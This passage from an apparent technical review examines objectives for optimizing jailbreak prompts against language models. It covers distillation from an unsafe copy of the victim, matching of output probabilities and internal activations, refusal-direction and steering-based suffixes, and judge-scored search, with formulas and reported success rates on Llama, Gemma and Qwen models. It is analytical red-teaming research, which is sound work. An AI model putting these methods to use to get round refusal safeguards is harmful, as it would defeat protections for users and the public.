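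One reason to use a copy of the victim as the teacher is that the victim is more likely to be able to produce that copy's answers. A search wastes effort if its target is text the victim would rarely write, such as "Sure" for Llama-3. A copy keeps most of the victim's habits. For the same request, the copy of Phi-3 began with "Here is a guide" and went straight to numbered steps, while the copy of Llama-3 began with "Here's a step-by-step guide" and listed materials first. Each victim's target was its own copy's answer.

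A shared vocabulary matters when the search compares output probabilities, because each term of the cross-entropy pairs the two models' probabilities for the same token. If the teacher has a single token for "sunny" and the victim splits the word into "sun" and "ny", the teacher's probability for "sunny" has no counterpart in the victim's output. A copy of the victim has the same tokenizer, so each of its token probabilities has a counterpart.

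Comparing activations requires the two models to be even more closely related. A shared architecture makes it possible to subtract one residual stream from the other, but the difference may be meaningless if the models were trained separately from different random starting points, because they can store the same information in different positions in the stream. A lightly altered copy still stores information in the same positions as the victim. For this version of the attack, Thompson and Sklar kept the copy even closer to the victim by fine-tuning only the earliest layers.

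An unrelated model can't easily supply the numbers that go with each token, but it can still supply text, as uncensored models did for Zhu and colleagues, because the victim's tokenizer can split any text into its own tokens.

### What the victim picks up besides compliance

The distance between teacher and victim reflects every difference in their output probabilities, whatever its cause. Suppose that both models would give a pancake recipe, but the teacher begins the method with "1." nine times in ten and with "First" the rest of the time, while the victim does the reverse. The cross-entropy on that token is about 2.08. A prompt that asks for a numbered list could make the victim's probabilities match the teacher's, which would lower the cross-entropy to about 0.33. This would register as progress in the search, although the victim would be no more likely to answer than before.

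Something like this may have happened in Thompson and Sklar's attack on three models at once. The prompt their search found ended with a jumble of phrases about formatting, which they suspected reflected how their teachers tended to format answers. The phrases were in the part of the prompt after the request. When they deleted that whole part, success on Llama-2 fell from 90% to 1%, whereas deleting everything before the request left it at 43%. So the closing part was essential, but it also contained other material, and they didn't test the formatting phrases separately. The phrases might have helped the jailbreak directly, or they might only have made the victim's answers look more like the teachers'.

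The teacher's mistakes are also a problem, because the methods that remove refusals most thoroughly can also do the most damage. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost ability and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for the highest possible harmfulness score, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Murphy and colleagues produced a version of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model that refused only 1.7% of harmful requests and scored over 93% for harmfulness, higher than the version they chose to report. An experimenter choosing a teacher by harmfulness score alone would have picked the higher-scoring version, but when Murphy and colleagues read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that their quality was much worse.

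A poor teacher probably harms this attack less than it would harm ordinary distillation, where the student's weights absorb the teacher's errors. The attack leaves the victim's weights and knowledge unchanged. The search compares the two models only on the opening of the teacher's answer, and when the finished prompt is used, the victim writes the whole answer itself. A poor teacher is more likely to waste the search, because the prompt would push the victim to imitate clumsy or mistaken text that it would not otherwise produce. Thompson and Sklar did not compare better and worse teachers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

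## Matching the teacher's output probabilities

Output matching scores a prompt by how closely the victim's next-token probabilities match those of its unsafe copy. Thompson and Sklar's procedure for a single request has four steps.

1. The teacher receives the plain request and writes the first part of an answer, $t_1, \dots, t_K$. This text stays the same for the rest of the search.
2. The program feeds the text to both models. The teacher reads it after the bare request $q$, and the victim reads it after the request with the attack text $a$ around it.
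3. At each position in the text, both models give a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The program measures how far apart the two distributions are.
4. It averages these distances over the positions.

The teacher's input never changes, so the program can compute the teacher's output probabilities once and reuse them for every candidate prompt. The victim needs only one pass per candidate because it does not have to generate the answer.

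*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), which is about ordinary training, calls this arrangement teacher-forced soft distillation because the student learns from soft targets on text the teacher wrote. In the on-policy alternative, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

Under teacher forcing, the program compares the models at the tenth token as though the victim had written the previous nine, even if the victim would have refused at the first. A prompt could therefore match the teacher well on text that the victim would never reach. This is probably why Thompson and Sklar keep prefix forcing for the first $F$ tokens of the teacher's answer and use distillation only for the rest. They average each part separately and add the two averages, so if five forced tokens precede twenty matched ones, each forced token counts four times as much as each later one.

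### The formula and the order of its arguments

Write $T_i(x)$ for the teacher's probability of token $x$ at position $i$, given $q$ and the answer so far, and $V_i(x)$ for the victim's, given $a$, $q$ and the same answer so far. The output-matching loss is the average cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{match}}(a) = -\frac{1}{K-F} \sum_{i=F+1}^{K} \sum_x T_i(x) \log V_i(x).$$

As in ordinary distillation, minimizing this loss also minimizes the KL divergence from teacher to victim, because the two differ only by the teacher's entropy, which is fixed.

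Thompson and Sklar's paper prints the two distributions the other way round, as $-\sum_x V_i(x) \log T_i(x)$, so the victim's probabilities are the weights. The paper also states that its cross-entropy equals KL divergence up to a constant. That isn't true of the printed version, because the two differ by the victim's entropy, which changes with the prompt.

The order affects which victim outputs score best. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens the probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. With the teacher first, the lowest possible cross-entropy is about 0.75, and the victim reaches it only by matching the teacher exactly. In the printed order, an exact match also scores 0.75, but a victim that puts all its probability on the first token scores lower, at 0.36. The search would then push the victim towards certainty about the teacher's top choice, which is closer to prefix forcing than to imitation.

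The printed order is probably a mistake. Distillation papers usually put the teacher first, as *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) does, and only that order fits Thompson and Sklar's statement about KL divergence. Their combined formula is also missing a minus sign in the forcing term. As printed, that term would be the same for every prompt.

Some researchers reverse the KL divergence on purpose. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) explains that putting the teacher first penalizes the student for giving too little probability to any token the teacher is likely to produce, while the reverse order penalizes it for choosing tokens the teacher is unlikely to produce but lets it leave out some of the likely ones. A victim that refuses scores badly in either order, so both could steer a search away from refusal. The two would differ more once the victim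 had begun to comply.

### One position, worked through

For example, a victim model might refuse to give pancake recipes. After "For the batter," in its answer, the teacher gives "mix" a probability of 0.70, "whisk" 0.25 and "sorry" 0.05. With an early attack text, the victim gives "sorry" a probability of 0.98. A later attack text brings the victim's probabilities close to the teacher's. A prefix-forcing search might have a fixed target with "whisk" in this position.

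| Victim's probabilities for "mix", "whisk", "sorry" | KL divergence from the teacher | Loss for forcing "whisk" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 3.63 | 4.61 |
| 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.39 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 1.53 | 0.11 |

Both losses fall from the first row to the second because both objectives reward the victim for moving away from "sorry". In the second row, the output-matching loss is almost at its minimum for this position, while the forcing loss is still 1.39.

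Hinton and colleagues give a formula for the pull each objective exerts on a token's logit, which at the normal temperature is the target probability minus the student's probability. In the second row, output matching pulls on the three logits by 0.05, 0 and −0.05, so the search will find larger improvements elsewhere in the answer. Forcing pulls on them by −0.65, 0.75 and −0.10, which raises "whisk" mostly at the expense of "mix", although either word leads to a recipe. If the search succeeds with forcing, the victim ends up near the third row, where the forcing loss is close to zero but the victim is much further from the teacher. Thompson and Sklar's search doesn't compute these gradients, but it gives better scores to candidates that move the victim in the same directions.

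The example is somewhat unfair to prefix forcing because the target is the teacher's second most probable token. Thompson and Sklar generate text greedily, always taking the most probable token, so their teacher would have written "mix". Forcing "mix" in the second row gives a loss of only 0.43. The two objectives then mostly agree, except that forcing would keep pushing the probability of "mix" above 0.70.

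### The clamp

Thompson and Sklar also limit how much the search can gain from any one token. They replace each token's loss $x$ with

$$\mathrm{Clamp}[x] = \max(x, -\ln 0.6),$$

so that no loss counts as less than about 0.51. For a forced token, the limit takes effect when the victim gives it a probability of 0.6. Raising the probability further no longer improves the score, and the search has to work on other tokens.

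If a token has a probability of 0.6, a victim that decodes greedily will output it, since no other token can have more than 0.4. But chat services often sample tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and the victim would then produce a run of five such tokens only about 8% of the time.

The clamp affects the matching term unevenly because it applies to cross-entropy, which includes the teacher's own entropy. In the pancake example, the teacher's entropy is 0.75, so the loss is above the limit even when the match is perfect, and the clamp never takes effect. Suppose the teacher instead gives "mix" 0.98 and the other two tokens 0.01 each. If the victim gives them 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, the cross-entropy is 0.46, which is below the limit even though the KL divergence is still 0.35. The search therefore stops early where the teacher's entropy is low, but can keep refining small differences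 where it is high. Thompson and Sklar note that the clamp breaks the equivalence with KL divergence. Clamping the KL divergence instead would have avoided this unevenness.

### Why match a distribution

One of the three reasons Thompson and Sklar give for using distillation is that it rewards the search less for forcing exact tokens, which should help the prompt work on other requests. The pancake example fits this, since the matched victim model could continue with either verb. The benefit should be largest when one prompt has to work for many requests, because the right words differ for each.

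Another argument for using a fine-tuned copy of the victim as the teacher is that the victim can produce the copy's answers more easily. This is a reason to take text from the copy, but not to match its probabilities, because an experimenter could get the same benefit by forcing the victim to output the same text token by token.

Hinton and colleagues also argued that soft targets let a student learn from less data, because soft targets carry more information than hard targets and make the gradient vary less between examples. However, they were describing soft targets with high entropy. In the middle of a stock phrase, a teacher may put almost all its probability on one token, and its full distribution then adds little information beyond the token itself. Any gain in data efficiency has to come from positions where the teacher gives substantial probability to several tokens.

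### The case for a single opening

Zhu and colleagues considered distillation and decided against it. They began by pointing out that prefix forcing is a special case of output matching. If the teacher is certain of the token $t_i$, then $T_i$ is 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and the sum over the vocabulary reduces to

$$-\log V_i(t_i),$$

which is the prefix-forcing loss. A fixed opening is thus equivalent to a teacher that always starts its answer in the same way. (The reduction requires the teacher to come first. In the printed order, the loss would be infinite as soon as the victim gave any probability to another token.)

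Zhu and colleagues then argued that such a teacher has two advantages over a more varied one. One sample describes it completely, whereas a teacher with many possible answers may take many samples. They had also found that prompts could drive the loss on a fixed opening close to zero, while a prompt that makes the victim imitate a varied teacher may not exist.

The point about samples is compatible with Hinton and colleagues, because the two groups are describing different things. At a single position, the program reads the teacher's exact distribution and needs no samples, but that distribution depends on the text before it. If the teacher might begin with a list of ingredients or with a memory of Sunday breakfasts, one answer shows only one of these routes, and a prompt that matches the teacher on that route may not match it on the other. Thompson and Sklar use one partial answer per request,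 so they don't have to sample many answers, but they match the teacher on only one route. This would be a serious fault if the aim were a faithful imitation, but a jailbreak needs only one route to a full answer.

There is some evidence from harmless text that a prompt can approximate a varied output distribution, not just a fixed opening. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a search for prompts that reproduce the effect of an ordinary prompt, judged by KL divergence on 100 documents generated from the original. The resulting prompts were often gibberish, but their effect was closer to the original's than that of prompts GPT-4 wrote from the same documents. In that experiment, however, the original prompt was already a perfect solution. An unsafe teacher has different weights from the victim, so there may be no prompt that makes the victim match it.

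*HDPO* (2026) describes a training method in which a model learns from a version of itself that has seen the correct answer. It calls the KL divergence between teacher and student at a position the realizability gap, and treats a small gap as a sign that the student can match the teacher without large changes to its weights. The paper proves that if the two models' logits differ by at most $d$ on every token, the gap is at most $d^2/2$. Bringing every logit to within 0.2 of the teacher's would therefore guarantee a gap of 0.02 or less. A jailbreak can't change the weights, so the relevant gap is the smallest one that any prompt could leave. The bound doesn't establish whether a prompt can bring the logits within 0.2 of the teacher's.

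The published losses don't settle the question either. A loss near zero shows that a prompt can make the victim produce a fixed opening, but when the teacher is uncertain, the cross-entropy can't reach zero even for a perfect match, so a fair comparison would subtract the teacher's entropy first. The losses that Thompson and Sklar plot against prompt length also include the penalty for unreadable text, so they don't show how closely the victim matched its teacher. And an objective that is easy to satisfy isn't necessarily a good one, since victims often produced a forced opening and then refused.

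The objection therefore applies most to reproducing the teacher's full range of answers, which Thompson and Sklar didn't attempt. Their objective is a compromise that forces a short opening, then matches the teacher more loosely along a single answer. Neither group compared output matching with well-chosen openings under the same search, which would show whether the looser matching is worthwhile.

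### Scoring the victim's own answers

In 2025, three groups proposed other replacements for the fixed target. These replacements don't need an unsafe teacher, and they all use what the victim would write in some way.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, return to what a jailbreak is meant to achieve. They maximize the average score that a judge model would give to the victim's answers:

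$$\max_a \ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{victim}(a, q)}\,[R(y)].$$

If the judge's score $R$ is an accurate probability that the answer $y$ is harmful, this average is the victim's overall chance of giving a harmful answer.

The difficulty is that at the start of a search nearly every answer is a refusal, so the average is close to zero for all candidates. Geisler and colleagues get around this by choosing which answers to look at. Each round uses up to four: a standard agreeable opening that the victim continues, a random answer, the victim's greedy answer and, once one exists, the most likely harmful answer found so far. The loss then raises the probability of an answer if its score is above the average of the others and lowers it if the score is below. If the scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for instance, the first answer gets a weight of 0.8 and the others about −0.27 each. (The actual method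 adds a small correction for rounds where all the answers are harmful or all are harmless.)

Prefix forcing is a special case here too, where the fixed opening is the only answer and gets a score of 1. In the full method, the opening mainly helps the attack get started. In one run on Llama-3-8B, the opening became more likely during the first steps, then less likely after the victim's greedy answer had turned harmful in a different way. Some successful attacks led the victim to refuse in its first sentences and answer later. An objective that scores only the opening would count these as failures.

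With GCG as the search method, the new objective raised the success rate on 200 requests from 35% to 73% on Llama-3-8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama-2-7B. The gain depended heavily on which answers the objective used. On Llama-3, adding only a random answer to the standard opening barely changed the success rate. Including the best harmful answer so far raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%.

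The judge that guided these GCG attacks also graded them, so some of the improvement could come from prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues reduced this risk in a second experiment with a different search, PGD, by using one judge during the attack and another for the final grading. The success rate still rose from 57% to 69% on Llama-3 and from 54% to 84% on Google's Gemma-1.1-7B, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama-2.

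Output matching requires no judge during the search, but it does not directly measure whether an answer is harmful. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher would score text written by the victim, would provide little guidance at the start, although it could partly combine the two approaches. The victim would mostly write refusals, and the teacher's probabilities for the rest of a refusal would not be very informative. Geisler and colleagues faced the same problem and solved it by supplying the agreeable opening.

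Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, question the emphasis on making a single answer harmful. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 5% of the time, an attacker who asks 50 times will succeed at least once in 92% of cases. One step of GCG also takes about 92 times as much computation as generating one more answer. Beyer and colleagues found that sampling many answers raised the success of existing attacks by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computation.

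This suggested an objective with no target, in which the search looks for a prompt that maximizes the entropy of the victim's first token, so that its answers begin in as many different ways as possible. In the pancake example, a distribution with "sorry" at 0.98 has an entropy of 0.11, the teacher's distribution has 0.75, and three equally likely tokens would have 1.10. The objective contains no information about which answers are harmful. It only makes the usual refusal less certain, and repeated sampling has to find the harmful answers.

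On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps of GCG with this objective produced at least one harmful answer among 50 for 64% of requests, compared with 46% for the standard opening. After 250 steps, the rates were 84% and 79%. But when only one answer per request counted, the standard opening did better, at 37% compared with 29%. Also raising the entropy of later tokens didn't help and sometimes made the answers incoherent.

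Beyer and colleagues also found that GCG's optimization mainly reduced refusals. The share of non-refusals that were seriously harmful hardly changed during the search. The same was true when they used Geisler and colleagues' objective, even though it rewards harmfulness directly, and they could not explain why. They didn't test distillation. If it works in the same way, most of its benefit would come from the positions where the victim might still switch to a refusal, and copying the teacher's exact preferences elsewhere would add little.

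Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, keep prefix forcing but change the target during the search. Each round samples answers from the victim using the current attack text, and a judge scores them for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and the absence of a refusal. The search then forces the opening of the best answer for a few steps before sampling again, so each new target is at least something the victim can produce. Xiu and colleagues object that even well-selected openings stay fixed once the search begins, while changes to the attack text alter which answers are likely. The same objection applies to Thompson and Sklar's teacher text.

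The method eventually succeeded on every test request for 40 open models of up to 32 billion parameters when the number of rounds was unlimited. It averaged 98.8% success on four models when all methods had the same limit on updates to the attack text, compared with 53.2% for the best earlier attack and 29% for Zhu and colleagues' openings. Those openings reached 25% on Llama-3-8B. Zhu and colleagues had reported 55% on that model for attack texts of the same length, using a longer search and a different judge.

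The improvement may come as much from sampling as from the moving target. Every round gives the victim another chance to produce a harmful answer, and the limit on updates doesn't count the answers the program samples. On Llama-3-8B, at least half the requests needed only one round, and the average attack text was about three tokens long, which leaves little room for optimization. Xiu and colleagues also used the same five criteria to choose targets and to grade the final answers.

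## Matching the teacher's internal activations

Thompson and Sklar's other objective compares the intermediate activations of the victim and its unsafe copy. It is a simplified form of the hints that Romero and colleagues used to train thin networks. On CIFAR-10, Romero's team paired the student's 11th layer with the teacher's 2nd, whereas Thompson and Sklar compare the same layer in both models.

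As with output matching, both models read the opening of an answer that the teacher wrote. Write $x^{\text{victim}}_{l,i}(a,q)$ for the victim's residual stream after layer $l$ at the position where it predicts answer token $i$, given the attack text $a$ and the request $q$. Write $x^{\text{teacher}}_{l,i}(q)$ for the teacher's, given the bare request. The activation-matching loss is the average squared distance between them:

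$$L_{\text{act}}(a) = \frac{1}{K-F} \sum_{i=F+1}^{K} \big\| x^{\text{victim}}_{l,i}(a,q) - x^{\text{teacher}}_{l,i}(q) \big\|^2.$$

The first $F$ tokens again have a prefix-forcing loss of their own.

Thompson and Sklar's paper doesn't make clear how well activation matching works. Their headline success rates, including the 93% to 99% for prompts optimized for one request and one model, all come from output matching. Activation matching appears only in some example attacks on Llama-2, and the main tables do not compare the two losses. The examples can't be used to compare them either, because those runs also forced a shorter opening and put more weight on readability. Outside the paper, mikes used activation matching to test a defence called circuit breakers. The case for activation matching is therefore based mostly on its design and on experiments with related objectives.

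### A teacher altered only near the input

Thompson and Sklar fine-tuned every layer of the teacher for output matching. For activation matching, they fine-tuned only the first four of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, so the two models have identical weights in layers 5 to 32. They compared the models' activations at layer 20.

Because of this, all of the fine-tuning's changes have taken effect by layer 20. If the teacher complies where the victim refuses, their residual streams must already differ at that layer, since the remaining twelve layers are the same in both. If Thompson and Sklar had also altered layer 25, the victim could match the teacher exactly at layer 20 and still refuse, because the teacher's compliance might depend on the change at layer 25.

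The victim's early layers still have their original weights, so the attack text has to reproduce the teacher's activations in another way, mainly through attention. The layers between the fourth and the twentieth give it more opportunity to do so. Adjusting only four layers may make the teacher weaker, since they contain far fewer weights than thirty-two.

### What a perfect match would guarantee

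Suppose the search found a text that made the two streams equal at layer 20 for every position in the prompt and the answer. Layer 21 has the same weights in both models, so it would add the same vector to each stream. The same applies to every later layer, so the streams would stay equal through the last layer, and both models would give every token the same probability. Matching the outputs would not guarantee matching activations, however, since different activations can lead to the same output.

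The actual loss covers only the answer's positions. It can't cover the whole prompt because the victim's prompt contains the attack text and the teacher's does not, so many positions have no counterpart. Even where the words are the same, as in the request, the teacher's altered early layers may have encoded them differently. Attention in layers 21 to 32 reads from all of these positions, so the two models can still diverge when the loss is zero.

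In a made-up example, one number represents refusal, and positive values lead to a refusal. Both models have −1 at the current answer position after layer 20. Layer 21 adds the average of the values at an earlier answer token and at the request. The earlier answer token has −1 in both models. The request has −1 in the teacher, whose early layers no longer mark it as harmful, but 6 in the victim. The teacher's value at the current position becomes −1 + (−1 − 1)/2 = −2, while the victim's becomes −1 + (−1 + 6)/2 = 1.5, which leads toward a refusal even though the two models matched at this position one layer earlier.

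Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations, then searched for short suffixes that moved a harmful request's activations to the harmless side of the boundary. On a 16-layer Llama model, targeting a single layer about a third of the way up failed every time. The activations crossed the boundary at that layer but crossed back in later layers, and the model refused. Adding a target near the top raised the success rate to 54%, and using three targets spread through the model raised it to 100%.

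Thompson and Sklar's version should be less prone to this because they compare the models at a later stage, and because matching a whole vector is harder to reverse than being on one side of a boundary. They used one layer in the loss for simplicity, but mention that it could include several.

There is also evidence that the information later positions take from the prompt through attention can determine whether an attack works. Winninger and colleagues found attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry out attention) that focused on the harmful words of a request when a suffix failed and on the suffix when it succeeded. One of these heads was in layer 25 of a small model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that suppressing much of the information later positions take from a GCG suffix stopped the attack altogether. Some of this transfer happens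 before the comparison layer, where activation matching would register its effects, but the matching does not measure what happens above that layer.

### Matching everything or only refusal

Activation matching compares all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B's residual stream, though most of what the stream encodes has nothing to do with refusal. An alternative objective compares activations only along the refusal direction, which researchers usually estimate by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones.

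Suppose a stream has two dimensions, where the second is refusal and the first is everything else, such as the answer's topic and format. The teacher is at (4, −1). One candidate prompt puts the victim at (4, −1) and another puts it at (9, −1). Both match the teacher on refusal, so an objective that measures only refusal accepts both. The squared distance from the teacher is 0 for the first candidate and $(9-4)^2 = 25$ for the second.

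If $d$ is the difference between victim and teacher and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the squared distance splits into two parts:

$$\|d\|^2 = (d \cdot \hat r)^2 + \|d_{\perp}\|^2,$$

where $d_\perp$ is the part of the difference at right angles to the refusal direction. A refusal-only objective leaves out the second part.

The second part is useful if the prompt has pushed the victim off the subject. Winninger and colleagues saw this with their classifiers, which measured only how harmful a request looked. Many of their prompts led the model to mention the dangerous object in the request but then write harmless code named after it. They attributed this to the classifiers' training examples, which were mostly about hacking. Such a prompt resembles the candidate at (9, −1), and comparing the victim with a teacher that was answering the request should penalize it.

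Comparing the full activations also avoids the need to find the right direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse with varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and weaken attacks that delete a single direction. An objective based on a single direction would miss the other dimensions of refusal, whereas the squared distance includes every dimension in which the teacher and victim differ.

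Romero and colleagues had a loosely similar result with image classifiers. Their student reached 91.6% accuracy when they trained a middle layer to imitate the teacher, compared with 88.2% when they trained its hidden layers on the correct labels. They suggested that pushing a middle layer straight towards the final classification is too aggressive. However, their training changed the student's weights, while a jailbreak can change only the prompt.

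The stricter requirement hurts when the other dimensions don't matter. Suppose a third candidate puts the victim at (4, 2), where it refuses. The squared distance from the teacher is 9, so the search would rank this candidate above the one at (9, −1), where the victim doesn't refuse. If the first axis represents only a preference for numbered lists, that ranking is wrong. With thousands of dimensions, small differences in style could add up to more than the difference in refusal, and squaring gives the largest differences extra weight.

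Winninger and colleagues tried an objective with both parts. One term moved the activations along the refusal direction, and the other kept the remaining dimensions close to their values for the original request. The second term contributed little, which counts somewhat against the stricter demand. But that term kept the victim near its own activations on a request it would refuse. Thompson and Sklar pull the victim towards the activations of a complying model, which may be a more informative target.

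### Pushing activations along one direction

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, tested objectives that use only the refusal direction and need no teacher. They kept GCG's search but replaced its loss. Their simplest objective is

$$(h \cdot \hat r)^2,$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the instruction. It is lowest when the stream has no component along the refusal direction. Another version drops the square, so the search keeps pushing the component further below zero. The other three average the squared component over all positions in one layer, over all layers at one position, or over all layers and positions. The candidates at (4, −1) and (9, −1) tie under the first two, since the first coordinate never enters the formula.

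For each objective, Cakar and colleagues optimized one suffix on Llama-2-7B and tested it on new harmful requests. They scored the answers with two harmfulness classifiers, Llama Guard and HarmBench, and with the phrase test common in GCG studies, which only checks for stock refusals. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Phrase test | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39 | 0 | 0 |
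| GCG with a fixed opening | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| One layer, one position, towards zero | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| One layer, one position, below zero | 81 | 3 | 3 |
| One layer, all positions | 81 | 3 | 1 |
| All layers, one position | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| All layers, all positions | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Refusal direction deleted from the model | 98 | 54 | 62 |

On the phrase test, all five objectives equal or beat GCG, and the broadest one does almost as well as deleting the direction. Cakar and colleagues conclude that refusal is distributed over the whole computation. The classifier results support this conclusion much less. The classifiers flagged almost no harmful answers from any of the suffixes, and HarmBench scored the broadest objective below the simplest. The phrase test also gave a 39% success rate with no attack, so it clearly counts many harmless answers as successes.

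The suffixes seem to have changed how Llama-2 worded its answers much more than whether it helped. A single direction may still be a reasonable target, because deleting the same direction produced harmful answers more than half the time. The searches were short, and GCG with its usual loss also scored zero with both classifiers. A longer search might have come closer to the effect of deletion.

Winninger and colleagues reported much higher rates on four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their classifier-based objective succeeded on 80% to 91% of requests and their refusal-direction objective on 40% to 95%, compared with 0% to 85% for GCG. The classifiers pointed almost exactly along the refusal direction, so the two objectives should have been nearly equivalent. The researchers could not explain the difference but suspected a poor choice of loss for the refusal-direction version. Their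 rates may be too high, because Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, rescored their outputs with HarmBench and found substantially lower success.

### Imitating a steered model

Akar's method falls between a single-direction objective and Thompson and Sklar's. It starts with steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's residual stream while it runs. Adding a vector that points from English towards German makes the model answer in German, and subtracting the refusal direction makes it refuse less. Akar records the activations that steering produces, then uses GCG's search to find a suffix that brings the unsteered model's activations close to them.

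The loss is the squared distance to the full steered activation, summed over four layers. It therefore penalizes changes in every dimension, even though the target differs from the normal activation along only one direction per layer. Akar compares activations at the chat-format tokens between the prompt and the answer because, unlike the answer's tokens, they are the same for every request. Thompson and Sklar avoid the problem of varying answer tokens by fixing the teacher's text in advance.

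The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B in percent. The German results are based on 30 requests, and the refusal results on 22 harmful requests. The cosine objective, which Akar adapted from Winninger and colleagues, depends only on the angle between the activation and the steering vector.

| Method | Answers in German | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering itself | 90.0 | 50.0 | 81.8 |
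| Suffix, squared distance | 86.7 | 27.3 | 90.9 |
| Suffix, cosine | 53.3 | 22.7 | 100.0 |
| GCG with a fixed opening | 36.7 | 13.6 | 36.4 |

A suffix reproduced nearly all of the effect of steering for German, but little more than half for refusal. The refusal result was weaker partly because steering itself produced harmful answers to only half the requests. The suffixes produced them for well under half, although they avoided refusal phrases more often than steering did.

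Akar also tracked the distances while searching for suffixes meant to work on many requests, and found no strong difference between German and refusal. Similar reductions in distance led to very different changes in behaviour. Akar concludes that matching activations is a useful stand-in for the behaviour but does not guarantee it. Akar also suggests that the refusal vector may have more to do with avoiding certain phrases than with giving harmful help.

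Squared distance clearly did better than the cosine objective for German. For refusal, the difference was six harmful answers against five, which is too small to mean much. Squared distance also did not always beat a fixed opening. On Qwen3-1.7B, GCG got harmful answers to 50% of requests, compared with 41% for Akar's method.

The search over tokens partly limited how closely the model could match its teacher. With weaker steering, ordinary suffixes made Gemma answer in German 53% of the time. The rate rose to 97% when Akar replaced the tokens with arbitrary vectors, which gradient descent can adjust smoothly. No user could type such vectors, but the result shows that the model's weights did not prevent a closer match. Akar didn't report the same test for refusal. In the refusal experiments, doubling the length of the search raised harmful answers from 27% to 32% on Gemma and from 41% to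 55% on Qwen.

Akar also tested whether to match activations at the request's own positions, which Thompson and Sklar leave out. Text placed after a request can't affect these activations, because they depend only on the request and what comes before it, but text placed in front can. In Akar's tests of such prefixes for German, including the request's positions lowered success from 60% to 33% at the usual steering strength and helped slightly only at the weakest. Matching more positions comes closer, in theory, to guaranteeing that the model behaves like the teacher, but the search then has to match more activations with the same few tokens.

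The results also give little support to Thompson's hope that attacks on middle layers would carry over to other models. One suffix that Akar optimized on 22 harmful requests worked on 45% of them with Gemma-2-2B but on none with the larger Gemma-2-9B. The success rate of a suffix from Qwen3-1.7B fell from 45% to 9% on Qwen3-4B, though it was 32% on the similarly sized Qwen2.5-1.5B. With no suffix, the four main models in the study gave harmful answers to 5% to 14% of requests.

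Akar proposes taking the target from another model that already shows the desired behaviour, as Thompson and Sklar had done in 2024. The advantage over a steered target is that the activations come from a teacher that complies using the same upper layers as the victim, and an experimenter can check that it complies before starting the search. Steered activations may not lead to compliance even in the steered model. Winninger and colleagues found that after steering at one layer, a model's activations tended to drift back towards refusal in the next few layers.

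### Whether a prompt can reach the target

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under assumptions that fit most current models, almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces steered activations. A model can read only a finite number of prompts, and each one produces a single point in a continuous space. These points fill almost none of the space, so adding a steering vector to one of them almost surely gives activations that no prompt produces. Even if someone chose a vector to match another prompt's activations at one token, the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

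Mishra and colleagues also looked for such prompts in three models with up to about a billion parameters, using a procedure that tests every token in the vocabulary at each position. The procedure recovered the original prompt from normal activations every time, but failed at the first token when the activations were steered. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

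The theorem doesn't cover Thompson and Sklar's teacher, which has different weights rather than an added vector. An exact match would still be extremely unlikely, for much the same reason, but a jailbreak doesn't need one. Mishra and colleagues don't establish how close a prompt can get, and Akar's German suffixes show that an imperfect match can reproduce a behaviour.

A jailbreak may not need to match the teacher's activations. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before a new harmful request, an established way of jailbreaking models with long prompts. On Llama-3.2-1B, the attack began to work at 32 examples. But the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and moved further away as examples were added. If an unsafe teacher's activations resemble steered ones, activation matching would have scored these working jailbreaks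 as worse than the request alone.

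## How much the distillation objective contributes

In July 2024, Thompson and Sklar tested output matching on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had published with GCG. They ran a separate search for each request on each victim model. GPT-4o then rated the model's answer from 0 to 1 for whether it was harmful and did what the request asked, and ratings above 0.8 counted as successes. The attack succeeded on 96% of the requests with Llama-2-7B, 93% with Llama-3-8B, 95% with Phi-3-mini and 99% with Vicuna-7B.

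For comparison, Thompson and Sklar listed published results for other attacks on Llama-2, including 56% for GCG and 67% for COLD-Attack, which they considered the best earlier method for finding readable attacks. Their own prompts had an average perplexity of about 33, while GCG's had more than 100,000. (A perplexity of 33 means that a language model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely ones.) Their prompts still repeated tokens often, because these runs had no repetition penalty.

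### Why the gap with GCG has several causes

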